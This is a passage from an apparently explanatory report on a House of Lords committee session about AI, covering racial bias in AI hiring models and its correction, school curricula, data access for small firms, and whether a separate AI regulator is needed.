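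Black men did worse in the first experiment, while Black applicants did better in the second. The models and instructions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it is hard to explain both results as one old prejudice copied from the data. They fit the Leverhulme Centre's warning better than Sharma's sentence. Her optimism about correcting machines has more support. Karvonen and Marks found and neutralised the patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and sex, which nobody can do to an interviewer. This brought the gaps below 2.5 per cent in every case and usually below 1 per cent. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so a firm that wanted Sharma's review tool would have to run the name-swapping test on the model it used.

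### Schools, data and regulation

Baroness Rock asked how to interest more young people in technology. Luke wanted engineers to be role models, and de Rozairo wanted government to showcase successful projects, perhaps in transport. Sharma said that the country had to do "10 times better" and that every child should try AI in practice before deciding whether to study it. When Lord Levene asked whether AI should become another basic subject like English or maths, she said that schools should connect it to the subjects they already taught. She did not say who would train the teachers. Viscount Ridley then asked about retraining graduates from other fields, and only Luke answered.

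Lord Swinfen asked how small firms and researchers could get access to data, whether monopolies over it were a problem and whether the market was competitive. Sharma answered only the first question. She said partnerships were "piecemeal" and depended on finding the right person in a large organisation, so any organisation holding data should publish a clear procedure for requests. De Rozairo suggested that government draw up model agreements for firms without lawyers. Luke saw nothing wrong with companies profiting from large datasets they had secured.

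All three opposed a separate AI regulator, which Winfield had recommended to the committee in October. Sharma argued that finance, tax and healthcare differed too much, and that it was "hard to establish generic guidelines". Four questions earlier, she had wanted a single checklist for all of industry. The two positions are compatible if the checklist sets broad principles and each sector's regulator makes the detailed rules, but she did not explain this. She thought that the GDPR, the European data protection law due to take effect in 2018, covered AI "quite well" and gave useful guidance on explaining algorithms. She recommended another look soon, because systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, could now learn without human data.

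Lord Clement-Jones ended by allowing each witness one recommendation. De Rozairo chose wider adoption of AI, and Luke chose the skills to build complete systems. Sharma said that de Rozairo had taken hers and asked instead for the best school curriculum in the world, designed with industry. She did not use her recommendation to address bias or to repeat her request at question 80 for research funding. She added that AI was beginning to write its own code, which would change how children should learn to build things with it. By June 2026 Sellick was advising his small-business clients to have AI agents write code for them and build their websites and other tools.
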